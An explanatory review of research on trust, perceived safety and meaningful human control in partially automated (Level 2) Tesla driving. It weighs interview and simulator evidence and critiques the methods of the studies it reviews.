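# Perceived safety, trust and meaningful human control in automated driving: where they diverge

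## What partial automation asks of drivers, and what control, safety and trust mean here

Partial driving automation steers, brakes and accelerates a car while a human driver supervises it constantly and stays responsible for what happens. It is Level 2 on the scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body, which runs from 0 (no automation) to 5 (no driver needed). Psychologists study whether people feel safe in these cars and trust them, while philosophers and engineers ask whether a human still has enough control over the car that someone can fairly be held responsible for what it does.

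How safe drivers feel and how much they trust a car don't always match how well the car is working, so a maker can't measure those feelings and assume the car is under control. A driver can feel safe in a car whose sensors have just missed a lorry, and another can distrust a car that works as its maker intended. It is hard to say how often this happens, because most of the direct evidence comes from one set of interviews with Tesla users and one small simulator study.

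### One trip home

When a driver switches on partial automation on a motorway, the car stays in its lane, keeps its distance from the car ahead and brakes when traffic slows. More advanced systems also change lanes, take exits and turn at junctions. The driver barely has to steer or use the pedals, but she has at least as much to watch as before, because she must monitor both the road and how the car responds to it.

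Then the lane lines run out at some roadworks and the car drifts towards a barrier. If the car gives no warning, the error is a silent failure. The driver has to notice the drift, decide that the car isn't going to correct it, and take over by overriding the automation or switching it off. She may have a second or two to do this. A Level 3 car would ask her to take over when it reached its limits. A Level 2 car may not, so the main safeguard is her own attention, which tends to fade as she gets used to a car that behaves well.

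*Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025) reprints Tesla's notice to users of its "Full Self-Driving Beta", or FSD Beta. Tesla warned that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time", so drivers must keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to act immediately. A driver who fails to step in may be liable for the crash.

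The law on responsibility at Level 2 is unsettled. Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, cite legal work that places Level 2 in an "awkward middle", where neither negligence law nor product liability law clearly divides responsibility between the driver and the automation. They also quote a concession in 2018 American government guidance that a very good Level 2 system and a Level 3 system may look the same to an average driver. This is worrying because Level 2 demands much more of the driver.

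Most of the driver studies concern FSD Beta and Tesla's simpler Autopilot. Tesla has since dropped "Beta" from the name, and its current product, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), is still Level 2. Ford's equivalent is BlueCruise. Estimates of how common such systems are vary. Mukherjee and colleagues cite one figure of 46.5 percent of new American cars by mid-2022 and another of 85 percent for a broader category in the same year. Both figures are now old. Some of the evidence from drivers is also dated because the software has changed. A complaint about how FSD Beta changed lanes may no longer apply to its successor, though drivers still have the same duty to supervise.

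### The responsibility gap

For most machines, the operator is responsible for the consequences if the machine works as its maker specified, and the maker is responsible if it doesn't. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) explains why this seems fair. A manual describes what the machine will do, so the operator can predict its behaviour and therefore control it. Someone who burns his house down with a candle has only himself to blame, unless the candle exploded. He can then blame the manufacturer, because people don't expect candles to explode.

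Matthias thought that learning machines break this rule. He imagined a Mars vehicle that learns from its own video images which terrain is easy to cross, and then drives into a hole. The operator did not tell it to drive there. The programmer wrote a sensible algorithm, but the vehicle based its fatal decision on experience it had gathered after landing. Nobody had enough control over the decision to be fairly held responsible for it. Matthias called such cases the responsibility gap.

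Level 2 cars fit the old rule badly for a simpler reason, unrelated to learning. If the maker warns that the car may do the wrong thing at any moment, then almost any error counts as normal operation, and the driver is responsible for it. But the warning doesn't help her predict the errors, and the old rule's handover of responsibility was fair because users could predict what the machine would do.

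### Meaningful human control: tracking and tracing

Meaningful human control is the requirement that an automated system respond to the relevant human reasons and that a human can properly answer for its behaviour. The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces it to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36 and notes that it still has no universally accepted definition. Research on cars mostly follows *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), which tried to turn the phrase into conditions that an engineer could design for.

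They first argue that having a human "in the loop" is not enough. A person may be able to press a button but lack the information or options to do anything useful. A person may also make a real difference to the outcome while badly misjudging what the machine can do. Both descriptions fit Level 2 drivers well.

Their alternative draws on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, which holds that a person is responsible for an action if the mental process behind it responds to reasons and is her own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see good reason to run into the street to help a stranger and still be unable to do it. We excuse her because the process doesn't respond to those reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory from a single mind to people and machines acting together, and derive two conditions from it.

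The **tracking condition** requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. "Reasons" covers what people want or expect of the car and what justifies it, from a moral rule down to a single steering movement. A car that does the right thing today meets the condition only if it would have behaved differently had the facts or the reasons been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake, which hid the fact that it was sorting by the snow in the wolf pictures rather than by the animals.

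The same condition failed in a fatal Tesla crash in 2016. The driver of a Model S had Autopilot on when a lorry crossed in front of him. The sensors did not recognise it, and he died. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, point out that the car was under his control in one limited sense, because it would have stopped if he had braked in time. But he also wanted to arrive alive, and the car failed to respond to that wish in two ways. It did not detect the lorry. Before that, it could not work out that he was not going to intervene, so it did not slow down and pull into the emergency lane when he failed to react to its repeated warnings.

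The **tracing condition** requires at least one person who understands the system and can fairly be held responsible for its behaviour. The word "tracing" comes from cases like drunk driving. A drunk driver may be unable to make a responsible choice at the moment of the crash, but we trace his responsibility back to his decision to drink. With an automated car, we may trace responsibility to someone other than the driver, such as a designer. That person must be in a position to understand both what the system can do and that others may justly blame her for it.

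The same person must have both the knowledge and the responsibility, and Level 2 has trouble meeting this condition. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe a manufacturer that knows the limits of its car but shifts responsibility to the customer through the terms and conditions. The customer knows that she is responsible, but overrates the car or her own ability to take over in time. Neither party therefore meets the condition. On their reading, the 2016 driver may have been in roughly this position. He may have had no training in supervising such a car, and a product name like "Autopilot" probably encouraged him to overrate it.

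Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven intend tracing to help prevent crashes as well as to identify who is responsible afterwards. Someone who understands the risks and knows she will answer for them has both the means and the motive to prevent a crash, so the absence of such people is dangerous even before anything goes wrong.

The account has limits, some of which are acknowledged in the account itself. Meaningful human control does not make a system good. In the military example, a commander uses a weapon that she knows can't comply with the laws of war, for an attack that she knows is unlawful. Under this account, the weapon is under meaningful human control and she is guilty. The account also leaves open whose reasons count as relevant. The suggested approach for cars is that the automation should always follow traffic law and sometimes follow unwritten conventions of the road, but should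 perhaps not follow one driver's private interpretation of those conventions. Reasonable people will disagree about cases in between. Two researchers could therefore agree on everything that a car did and still disagree about whether it was under meaningful human control, which makes such control hard to measure.

### Whose reasons, and how close to the wheel

Researchers sort "relevant reasons" to make them more manageable. They usually start from the traffic psychologist John Michon's 1985 division of driving into strategic planning (where to go), tactical manoeuvring (overtaking, say) and operational control (steering and braking). Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think this describes driving well but is too weak a test of control. By that test, a person who only picked the destination would count as in control of the car. Software would also count, as long as the car followed its commands,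 although no one can hold software to account.

They keep Michon's levels and add norms and values above them. That gives the four kinds of reason which Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, use for cars:

- Moral reasons, such as respecting traffic regulations.
- Strategic reasons, such as going home.
- Tactical reasons, such as overtaking.
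- Operational reasons, such as steering.

The reasons are ordered from distant to near. A near reason is simple and usually comes just before the movement it explains. A distant reason is more complex and affects the car only through nearer ones. One movement can have several reasons at once. For example, the car steers right because the driver wants to leave the motorway, which she wants to do so that she can get home and be in bed early.

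People can also be near or distant. The driver is usually the closest. The maker and the lawmaker are further off, but their reasons still affect how the car drives, through software and regulations. A white paper from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF mentions a vehicle whose update makes it extra cautious, with a low top speed and a bigger gap to other traffic. A driver in a hurry would feel the effect of somebody else's reasons, possibly without knowing whose they were. People match these levels only roughly, though, since drivers also have distant reasons, such as wanting to get home safely.

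When reasons conflict, the car needs a policy. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio sketch a simple one, in which the car responds to the nearest reason available unless it clashes with a more distant one. They imagine Lucy, who dislikes automation and insists on driving herself through thick fog. Her car lets her steer until she nears a wreck in her lane that she can't see, then swerves round it, because carrying straight on would conflict with her own wish to get home safely. John comes the same way with his autopilot on. He sees the accident and wants to drive past, but his car overrides him, pulls over and calls the emergency services, because he has a duty to help.

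Lucy would probably thank her car, because the automation serves her reasons better than her own driving does. John's case is harder to like, and the paper doesn't necessarily advocate cars like his. A different policy could give the driver's immediate wishes more weight, and choosing between such policies is a moral and political decision. But the two stories support the conclusion that more human intervention doesn't always mean more meaningful human control, which many people would find odd at first.

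Studies of real drivers use a narrower version of these ideas. Suryana and colleagues counted a reason as tracked when the car did what the driver expected at the tactical or operational level, such as braking early enough for a stop sign. This is a sensible thing to look for in an interview, but it leaves out lawmakers, cyclists and everyone else outside the car. It also relies on the driver's own account of events, so the evidence about control comes from the same person as the evidence about feelings.

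### Perceived safety, trust and calibrated trust

Perceived safety is how safe a person feels in the car, whatever the actual risk. To measure it in the interviews, Suryana and colleagues searched the transcripts for words like "safe", "relax" and "glad", then read the passages they found.

Trust is harder to define. *Trust in automation*, a standard 2004 review by Lee and See, defines it as the attitude that someone or something will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you are vulnerable. They separate this attitude from intention and behavior. In their model, beliefs about the machine influence trust, trust influences the intention to use it, and that intention may or may not lead to actual use, which they call reliance. A driver can trust her car and still steer by hand because switching on the automation isn't worth the trouble for a two-minute trip. Other researchers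 they review define trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable. The driver studies rarely need so fine a distinction, so trust here means a person's willingness to rely on the system when something is at stake. But as Lee and See warn, drivers' behavior is not a reliable measure of their trust.

Perceived safety and trust are also hard to separate in the data. The interview researchers included "comfort" in their search terms for both. The concepts still differ, because a passenger with no say in whether the automation is on can feel safe or unsafe, whereas trust, as used here, involves being willing to depend on the automation.

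Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do in the situation at hand. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Overtrust encourages misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until they ran aground. Distrust encourages disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

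The resolution of a driver's trust is how closely it follows differences in the car's ability. If a car copes very well on motorways and very badly at roundabouts, and its driver trusts it only slightly less at roundabouts, her trust has poor resolution. Trust can also be specific to one function, so that a driver relies on the car to keep its lane but not to brake. At Level 2, these distinctions seem to matter more than any overall trust score, because a driver whose trust is right on average can still be badly wrong about what the car can do at a particular junction.

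### Why the two sides can part

Meaningful human control is a relation between a system, some people and a situation, whereas perceived safety and trust, as researchers measure them, are states of one person's mind. Control can therefore change while perceived safety and trust stay the same, and vice versa. Worn lane markings can make a car less responsive to its driver's reasons while she feels as relaxed as ever. A reassuring display could calm her without changing how the car drives.

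The driver's confidence grows out of trips she has made, whereas tracking depends partly on what the car would do in circumstances she hasn't met yet. Even three hundred quiet journeys are poor evidence of how it would handle a lorry across the carriageway. Some of the relevant people are also outside the car. A cyclist may have an excellent reason to want more room, which the driver's comfort won't reveal.

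Perceived safety and trust are still connected to meaningful human control. The tracing condition depends partly on somebody's state of mind, and a driver with calibrated trust already has much of the understanding it requires. She may still lack a fair share of the responsibility, or a real chance to act on what she knows. A car that keeps doing what its driver wants also tends to make her feel safe, often correctly.

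The table below compares the possibilities. It simplifies, because control comes in degrees and can lapse for a few seconds during a good trip. "Present" means that the car tracks the relevant reasons and that somebody meets the tracing condition. Lucy's story doesn't establish whether anyone meets the tracing condition, so the table relies on the assumption that someone does. The 2016 driver's confidence is also an inference, based on how long he went without touching the controls before the crash.

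| | Driver confident | Driver not confident |
|---|---|---|
| **Control present** | On a clearly marked motorway the car keeps its lane and its distance. The driver knows where it tends to fail, accepts her responsibility, keeps watching and feels at ease. | Lucy, in the story by Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, dislikes automation and drives herself through fog. Her car still serves her wish to get home safely and swerves round a wreck. |
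| **Control absent** | The Tesla driver in the 2016 crash leaves the controls alone for a long time. The car detects neither the lorry ahead nor the fact that he will not intervene. | The car brakes hard in the middle of a left turn for no reason that the driver can see. She feels unsafe, and neither she nor anyone else who understands the fault is in a position to answer for it. |

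## Drivers who feel safe although the car does not do what they wanted

A group at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands interviewed 103 Tesla users in 2022. In general, these drivers felt safe when the car did what they wanted and unsafe when it didn't. But in about a quarter of the interview passages where the car did something the driver hadn't wanted, the driver still felt safe or trusted the car.

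### The interviews

According to *I will raise my hand and say ‘I over-trust Autopilot’* (Nordhoff and Hagenzieker, 2024), the researchers looked for Tesla drivers in interest groups on Reddit, Facebook, Discord and similar sites, then wrote to other people those drivers suggested. They held the interviews over Zoom between February and June. Each participant worked through a form containing the questions, which gave the interviewer less chance to influence the answers. Participants explained how safe they felt with the automation on, when they felt unsafe, how far they trusted it and whether any of this had changed over time. The average interview lasted 78 minutes. Suryana (2026) reports an average transcript length of about 12,200 words in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, a dissertation that reprints the 2024 study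 of these interviews.

The participants were not typical drivers. Ninety-one percent were men and 30 percent were engineers. On average they had used Autopilot for more than two years and FSD Beta for about eight months. Drivers who found the car's mistakes intolerable had probably stopped using the software, and may never have joined a Tesla forum. The sample therefore probably contains a larger share of confident drivers than a random sample of owners would.

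They also trusted Autopilot much more than FSD Beta. Nordhoff and Hagenzieker report that 93 percent trusted Autopilot and nobody distrusted it, whereas 42 percent trusted FSD Beta and 36 percent distrusted it. This difference matters because the 2024 study counts remarks about both systems together, so praise for Autopilot on a motorway and complaints about FSD Beta at a city junction can end up in the same row of the results. The study also describes all the participants as members of the FSD Beta programme, but according to Nordhoff and Hagenzieker, 18 percent had access only to Autopilot.

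### From transcripts to counts

For the 2024 study, Suryana and colleagues reused these transcripts. They excluded four interviews in German, which left 99, and used only the answers to open-ended questions. The interviewers had not asked about meaningful human control, so relevant remarks could be anywhere in roughly 1.2 million words (99 times 12,200), and the researchers wrote a program to find them.

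The program removed short and common words and reduced most of the others to a base form. It then searched for words about four driving tasks: "accelerate", "brake", "lane" together with "change", and "lane" together with "keep". For perceived safety it searched for "safe", "happy", "relax", "comfort" and "glad". For trust it searched for "trust", "distract", "rely", "trustworthy" and, again, "comfort". When it found one of these words, it took a window of 20 words from that point and checked whether the window also contained a word of the other kind. One driver's complaint about hard braking in a left turn came up because "unsafe", which contains "safe", fell within 20 words of "brake". (Read literally, the published pseudocode would never retrieve anything, because it demands more matches than there are search words. The worked example is a better guide to what the program did.)

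The researchers then read the passages. Suryana judged whether the car had done what the driver expected and whether the driver's perception was positive or negative, then discussed the classifications with his co-authors. They don't report how often independent coders agreed, which would have been useful because several of the classifications are debatable.

The search probably also misses some bad experiences. It catches "unsafe" and "uncomfortable", because each contains one of the positive search words, but it doesn't include "scary" or "nervous". Nordhoff and Hagenzieker used a separate list of negative words for the same interviews, including "nervous", "anxious" and "terrifying". A driver who called a sudden stop scary and said no more about it may not appear in the 2024 counts.

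### What the counts show

In each cell of the results table below, the first number is the count of mentions where the car tracked the driver's reason, and the second is the count where it didn't. The totals and the sums in the text are calculated from the published figures.

| Perception | Accelerating | Braking | Lane changing | Lane keeping | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 2 / 2 | 19 / 7 | 9 / 4 | 11 / 0 | 41 / 13 |
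| Unsafe | 0 / 8 | 0 / 21 | 0 / 5 | 0 / 3 | 0 / 37 |
| Trust | 1 / 0 | 8 / 2 | 4 / 0 | 9 / 0 | 22 / 2 |
| Lack of trust | 0 / 4 | 1 / 5 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 9 |
| **Total** | 3 / 14 | 28 / 35 | 13 / 9 | 20 / 3 | 64 / 61 |

In 64 of the 125 mentions, the car tracked the driver's reason, and 63 of those perceptions were positive. In the other 61 it did not, yet 15 perceptions were still positive. Drivers in these interviews almost always felt good when the car did what they wanted, but their feelings were mixed when it didn't.

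This asymmetry makes sense. When the car does what the driver wanted, few things would make her feel unsafe. R084 (the researchers identify participants by number), for example, felt "completely safe" after the car braked for the vehicle in front faster than R084 could have. When the car does something unwanted, the driver's feelings also depend on other things that can make up for the mistake, such as whether she could correct it, how well the car usually drives, and whether she thinks its action was better than the one she wanted.

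Part of the asymmetry may come from the method, because the researchers often based both judgements on the same sentence. If a driver said that the car kept its lane well and that she felt safe, the researchers recorded a tracked reason and a positive perception. They had no vehicle data to check what the car did. The figure of 63 out of 64 may therefore largely reflect people's tendency to speak well of a car when they are happy with it. The 15 exceptions are more informative because in those cases the researchers judged that a driver had reported both unwanted behaviour and a good feeling.

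These figures count remarks, and one driver can make several. R074, for example, felt safe about lane changes but unsafe joining a motorway. Suryana and colleagues ran no significance test, and a standard one would have been misleading because it would treat all 125 remarks as independent when some come from the same person. "About a quarter" is a share of these remarks and doesn't estimate how many Tesla drivers feel safe when their car gets something wrong.

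The result also depends on the standard used to judge the car. In 2025, Suryana and colleagues returned to the interviews and compared four safety features with Tesla's own specifications. They found no case where a feature had failed and the driver still felt safe about it.

### Easy takeover

The 2024 study quotes drivers on six of the 15 exceptions and does not explain the other nine, including both about accelerating. In two of the six, the driver felt safe because taking over was easy.

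R047 keeps a foot on the accelerator almost all the time, ready to override the car if it brakes suddenly. "That's how I feel very safe," R047 said. R087 described approaching a stop sign in a car that wasn't slowing down soon enough. In that situation, R087 brakes manually and disengages the automation, but has never felt unsafe using it.

Suryana and colleagues explain such cases through perceived risk. Earlier studies found that people trust automation less when they perceive more risk, but a driver who can take over easily can reduce the risk as soon as she notices it, so her trust need not fall. Other interviews fit this explanation. One interviewee, R011, said, "I feel safe because I can take over at any time." Nordhoff and Hagenzieker also counted how often words about supervising the car appeared close to words about feeling safe or unsafe. They counted 120 cases for safe and 55 for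 unsafe, while the totals across everything they counted were much closer, at 1,771 and 1,531. This measure is crude, since "monitoring" can also refer to the camera that watches the driver.

But easy takeover can't be the whole explanation. R010 also brakes by hand, when the car creeps out into a highway or starts to pull into a gap that is too small. The braking evidently works, yet R010 concluded, "So I don't trust it." R087 did much the same thing and came away with the opposite feeling. Perhaps they felt differently because pulling out in front of fast traffic is more dangerous than stopping late at a sign. We can't tell from the study, because nobody coded how dangerous each situation was.

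Some takeovers may have little to do with danger. Suryana and colleagues cite research in which aggressive drivers were more likely to take over from a car programmed to drive defensively, although they felt about as safe in it as in one programmed to drive aggressively. These drivers may have taken over because they were impatient.

R047's habit also carries a risk that the study doesn't discuss. A driver who keeps a foot ready to override a mistaken stop could also override a correct one. In the 2025 analysis, R047 gratefully recalled an emergency stop for a hazard they had not seen.

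### Good experience

R103 taps the brakes or moves the stalk whenever the car does something that feels unsafe or even uncertain, and so goes in and out of FSD "all the time". R103 has still become more comfortable with the system. Suryana and colleagues attribute this partly to how easy it is to take over and partly to good experience. Trust that has built up over many reliable trips may recover quickly after a bad moment.

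R103 takes over because the car feels unsafe at that moment, and the growing comfort concerns the system as a whole, so this is not quite a case of feeling safe during a failure. It is also unclear why the comfort grew. R103 may have learned where the car goes wrong and when to step in, which would be a good reason to feel more comfortable, and the trust may then be well calibrated. But a driver who had merely stopped noticing small errors would report the same growing comfort.

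The wider interviews give this explanation mixed support. Nordhoff and Hagenzieker found words about experience close to words for feeling safe 134 times, and close to words for feeling unsafe 133 times. The result for trust looks much more supportive, at 95 to 2 in favour of high trust, but none of the search words they list for trust is plainly negative. Experience probably builds confidence in many drivers, but drivers also used the word to talk about bad experiences.

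### Belief that the car drives better

Two drivers felt safe because they thought the car was driving well in a way they hadn't expected. R074 was impressed when Autopilot moved into a lane that didn't look faster but proved faster about ten seconds later. This had happened too often for R074 to think it was a coincidence. R043 called the car a better driver on freeway turns and liked that it kept its indicator on throughout a lane change, since human drivers sometimes give only a couple of blinks.

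Both codings are doubtful. Suryana and colleagues say that the car did not track R043's reason because it signalled differently from a human driver. But R043 liked how it signalled, and nothing in the quotation suggests that R043 wanted anything else. R074's case is harder to judge. The car didn't choose the lane R074 expected, but it did serve R074's more distant reason, presumably to get ahead faster. Counting only tactical and operational reasons makes this look like a failure, although many people would call it good driving.

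Moving both mentions to the "tracked" column would make little difference to the asymmetry. 65 of 66 perceptions would be positive where the car tracked the driver's reason, and 13 of 59 where it didn't. But the move would remove the only two published examples of belief in a better driver.

R087 gave Nordhoff and Hagenzieker a clearer example of a car correcting its driver's mistake. On a trip to Mississippi, R087 tried to change lanes, but the steering wheel resisted so stiffly that R087 couldn't really turn it. The car had detected another vehicle, and R087 credits it with preventing a minor collision. Much as in the story of Lucy in the fog, the car blocked what the driver was trying to do at that moment but served the driver's wish not to crash.

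This kind of confidence is risky because drivers can't always tell such cases from ordinary errors while they are happening. A driver who trusts the car's choices over their own may see a strange manoeuvre as clever and let it continue. Drivers probably also remember the car's good lane choices better than its bad ones, because they make better stories, which adds to their confidence. Without vehicle data, nobody can say how often R074's car chose well. Most participants had a lower opinion of FSD Beta. Only 22 percent told Nordhoff and Hagenzieker that it was safer than a human, and 63 percent said that it wasn't.

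### Less fatigue, and the word "always"

R100 had to brake when a lorry with a very long trailer tried to turn into the lane. R100 nevertheless described becoming "pretty comfortable" and "pretty relaxed" with the system while still watching the road, and arriving less tired. Less fatigue is a benefit and could help explain why a driver still likes a system that makes mistakes, but it doesn't affect how well the car handles trailers.

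Suryana and colleagues mention this case only once, but it matters because it conflicts with the claim in their abstract that failures to track expected manoeuvres in dangerous situations "always resulted in low trust and perceived lack of safety". A lorry turning into the driver's lane sounds dangerous, and they coded the car as failing to track R100's reason, but R100 still trusted it.

They are more careful in the discussion, where they say that such failures "can contribute" to feeling unsafe, and in the conclusion, where they say only that the two are associated. But "always" remains in the abstract of the conference version, *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2024), and in the 2026 dissertation. The table doesn't separate dangerous situations from the rest, so it can't support "always", and the softer wording is more reliable.

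R100 is not a perfect counterexample either. The quotation is garbled, so it isn't clear whether the car or R100 failed to recognise the trailer. The remark about being comfortable may describe driving with the system in general rather than the moment with the lorry. Elsewhere in the interview, R100 said, "I am a cautious person, so I never trust it completely."

Such a driver was probably counted as an example of trust because of the word "comfortable". "Comfort" was a search word for both perceived safety and trust, so a passage containing it could go into either category, and Suryana and colleagues don't explain how they chose. Only two mentions in the table show trust after a failure to track, those of R100 and R103. In the quoted passages, both drivers say "comfortable" and neither uses the word "trust". R103 also appears to have been answering the interview question about whether perceived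 safety had changed over time. Both mentions could just as well belong under perceived safety. The study therefore has some evidence that drivers can feel safe when the car doesn't do what they want, but very little that they continue to trust it.

### A driver who withheld trust

Only one mention shows the opposite pattern, a tracked reason with a lack of trust. R015 thought Autopilot could probably react and brake faster than a human in an emergency. But someone still has to assess the situation, and R015 felt uncertain about that part, and so said, "I always have to rely on myself."

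Suryana and colleagues suggest that Tesla's warnings to drivers may explain this. Another driver, R017, made the connection explicitly and said, "By definition, I'm not allowed to trust it." If so, some of what the study counts as a lack of trust is drivers following the manual.

R015's attitude also seems sensible for Level 2, because R015 trusts the car more to react quickly than to judge a situation. A maker that tried to talk R015 out of this caution would probably make the car less safe. The coding is again open to question, because R015 gave an opinion about what the car could do and didn't describe a particular occasion when it had braked well.

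### Whether an easy override is already control

Suryana and colleagues present their exceptions as possible discrepancies between how drivers feel and meaningful human control. That interpretation may be premature for the drivers who felt safe because they could take over.

At the stop sign, the automation did not brake early enough, so it failed to track R087's reason. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven meant their account to cover people and machines acting together, and R087 and the car together did respond to that reason, because R087 was watching and pressed the brake. R087 also seems to know about this weakness and to accept that dealing with it is the driver's job, which partly meets the tracing condition. R087 feels safe because R087 has some control, so on this view the feeling conflicts with tracking by the automation alone, but perhaps not with meaningful human control as a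 whole.

A good objection to this is that if a working brake pedal were enough, practically every car would pass the test, including the Tesla in the 2016 crash, which Mecacci and Santoni de Sio regard as under its driver's control in only a limited sense. For an override to be usable when the driver needs it, she must notice the error, know what to do and have time to do it, and her intervention must be able to correct the error. R047 can cut short a mistaken stop by pressing the accelerator, but can't undo the first moment of braking, when the driver behind may already have had to react.

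Much therefore depends on how fast errors develop, and the drivers disagree about that. R007 thought that Autopilot's mistakes on the highway were slow enough for a driver to grab the wheel in time. R065 distrusted the system because it "can just do something wrong very fast", such as slamming on the brakes for a pedestrian at a crossing. Both may be right about the situations they had in mind. If R007 is right about highways, a driver there who feels safe because she can take over is judging the car fairly well, as long as she keeps watching. In R065's situation, she would be overestimating her ability to take over in time. Suryana and colleagues recommend that future studies use vehicle data as well as interviews. Such data could show how quickly errors develop and how soon drivers respond.

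Simulator data weakly suggest that being able to override a car makes people trust it more. In an exploratory analysis, Suryana found higher trust ratings where the car's path deviated more, which he interprets as the driver influencing it more. But trust also rose with longer overtaking times, which made a collision less likely in that scenario, so drivers may have trusted the car more because it felt safer.

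An easy override seems to count as real control, but only while the driver is ready to use it. Feeling safe can make drivers less ready. R074, who was impressed by Autopilot's choice of lanes, also said, "I feel safe enough to become complacent."

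## Drivers who feel unsafe although the feature works as specified

Some Tesla drivers feel unsafe even when a safety feature does what Tesla says it will do. R006's car, for example, gave a collision warning and braked hard for a car about 200 metres ahead that had plenty of time to finish its turn. In 2025, Suryana and colleagues reanalysed the interviews to test Tesla's safety features and classed this one as working. But R006 worried that the driver behind would rear-end the car, which is a good reason to dislike the braking. The published complaints about working features are mostly reasonable in this way, because Tesla's description of a feature covers less than the driver wants from it.

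### Two tests for four features

The researchers chose four features that affect safety directly:

- Automatic emergency braking detects vehicles or obstacles in the car's path and brakes if necessary.
- Forward and side collision warning alerts the driver to a possible collision with a slower or stationary vehicle, or with an obstacle alongside.
- Blind-spot monitoring warns the driver of a vehicle or obstacle in the blind spot during a lane change.
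- Lane-departure avoidance applies corrective steering to help keep the car in its lane.

The researchers applied two tests to each relevant interview passage. One was whether the feature had behaved as Tesla's website describes. They adapted this test from a much more complex international standard, Safety of the Intended Functionality, which deals with hazards caused by inadequate design when nothing has broken. The adapted test only compares the driver's account with Tesla's description.

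The researchers also judged whether the driver felt safe and trusted the feature, based on words such as "relax", "risk" and "rely". They used the comparison with Tesla's description to decide whether the car met the maker's expectations, and the driver's feelings to decide whether it met the driver's. They called the expectations "tracked" if the car met both and "partially tracked" if it met only Tesla's.

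The researchers found the passages by reusing the keyword search from 2024 and widening the word lists with GloVe, a model that finds words used in similar contexts. For "braking", this sensibly added "deceleration", but also "acceleration". The search for lane-departure avoidance looked for words like "road" or "highway" near words like "keeping" or "maintain", and could easily pick up general praise for Autopilot. R026 drove 7,500 miles from Connecticut to California and back, used Autopilot for 99 percent of the highway driving, and called it "pretty much flawless". The researchers counted this as a success for lane-departure avoidance, but R026 seems to be describing the steering that continuously keeps the car centred, not an occasional correction.

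### Results by feature

Lane-departure avoidance and blind-spot monitoring did best. More than 80 percent of the mentions of each described a feature that worked as Tesla says it does and a driver who felt good about it. For emergency braking and collision warning, mentions where the feature worked and reassured the driver were about as common as mentions where it failed and upset the driver. No mention described a feature that failed while the driver still felt safe.

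These are shares of what people chose to talk about, so they don't measure reliability. Emergency braking rarely activates, and drivers remember it when it does. A blind-spot display is useful on every trip, and R099, who has no peripheral vision on the right, had good reason to praise it.

The table gives examples of each combination that Suryana and colleagues found.

| Feature | Worked, driver felt safe | Worked, driver felt unsafe or distrustful | Failed, driver felt unsafe or annoyed |
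|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | Stopped when the driver had not seen the car ahead stop | Braked and hesitated in traffic | Braked for no real obstacle, or ignored debris |
| Collision warning | Warned of a car veering in from the next lane | Warned of a car that was still far away | Gave false alarms, or no alarm for debris |
| Blind-spot monitoring | Showed vehicles the driver could not see | Displayed its warning symbol in a place the driver disliked | Lost its view when bright sunlight hit the camera |
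| Lane-departure avoidance | Kept the lane on long highway trips | Kept the lane but passed too close to parked cars | Stayed in a lane that had become a turning lane |

The researchers mention the complaint about the symbol only in a footnote and leave blind-spot monitoring off their list of features with a gap between performance and trust. The feature meets both of their tests for the list, though one driver's opinion of a symbol is a minor problem.

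### Three complaints about working features

R006 complained about timing. Collision warning is supposed to alert the driver to possible collisions, but the description the researchers used doesn't specify how close or how likely a collision has to be. Almost any warning about a real vehicle would fit that description. The researchers mention "predefined braking thresholds" in their discussion but don't give any, so we can't check whether the car braked earlier than Tesla intended.

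R041 felt unsafe when the car kept to its lane but came "far too close" to vehicles parked on the right. R041 first called this uncomfortable rather than terribly unsafe, then a moment later called it very unsafe and stressful. Many human drivers would move over a little in case somebody opened a door. The feature only has to keep the car in its lane, so it worked as specified. Nobody measured the gap, so we can't tell whether it was dangerous or just unpleasant.

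R081 didn't mind the car braking and hesitating in heavy traffic, but did mind it when the road cleared and traffic sped up, because the drivers behind would expect R081 to keep going. Suryana and colleagues say that the emergency braking was still effective at preventing collisions, but the passage they quote doesn't mention any collision that it prevented. If the car was braking at speed without a reason, it was malfunctioning, and R081's case belongs in the last column of the table.

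R006 wanted the car not to brake so hard that the driver behind might hit it, and R041 wanted more room. Tesla's description leaves out both concerns, and the car responded to neither. The drivers' unease was therefore a fairly good sign that the car had failed to track some of their reasons, even though it had tracked Tesla's. A maker would be wrong to treat such complaints as a lack of trust and try to fix them with a reassuring message on the screen.

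### Phantom braking and missed hazards

Other drivers felt unsafe because the feature had gone wrong. R073 had to take over on a highway because the car was about to drive over a piece of wood without braking or giving a warning. R055's display rebooted about every three seconds, and each reboot set off a loud collision alarm.

Phantom braking was a common complaint. R078 said that on one-lane roads, the car sometimes misidentifies an oncoming vehicle as moving into its lane, then brakes and sounds a warning. Suryana and colleagues cite a 2023 simulator study by Paula and colleagues in which 78 percent of drivers could not override phantom braking. If the figure is similar on real roads, most drivers can't count on cancelling a mistaken stop, although those who keep a foot on the accelerator, as R047 does, may do better.

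The distinction between a malfunction and a working feature that annoys people is less clear than the table suggests. Both R006's car and R078's car reacted to a real vehicle but estimated the danger incorrectly. The researchers classed R006's warning as correct but premature and R078's as false. They could argue that the turning car was going to cross R006's path, whereas the oncoming car was never going to enter R078's lane. But they had no record of distances or speeds, so they had to rely on each driver's account.

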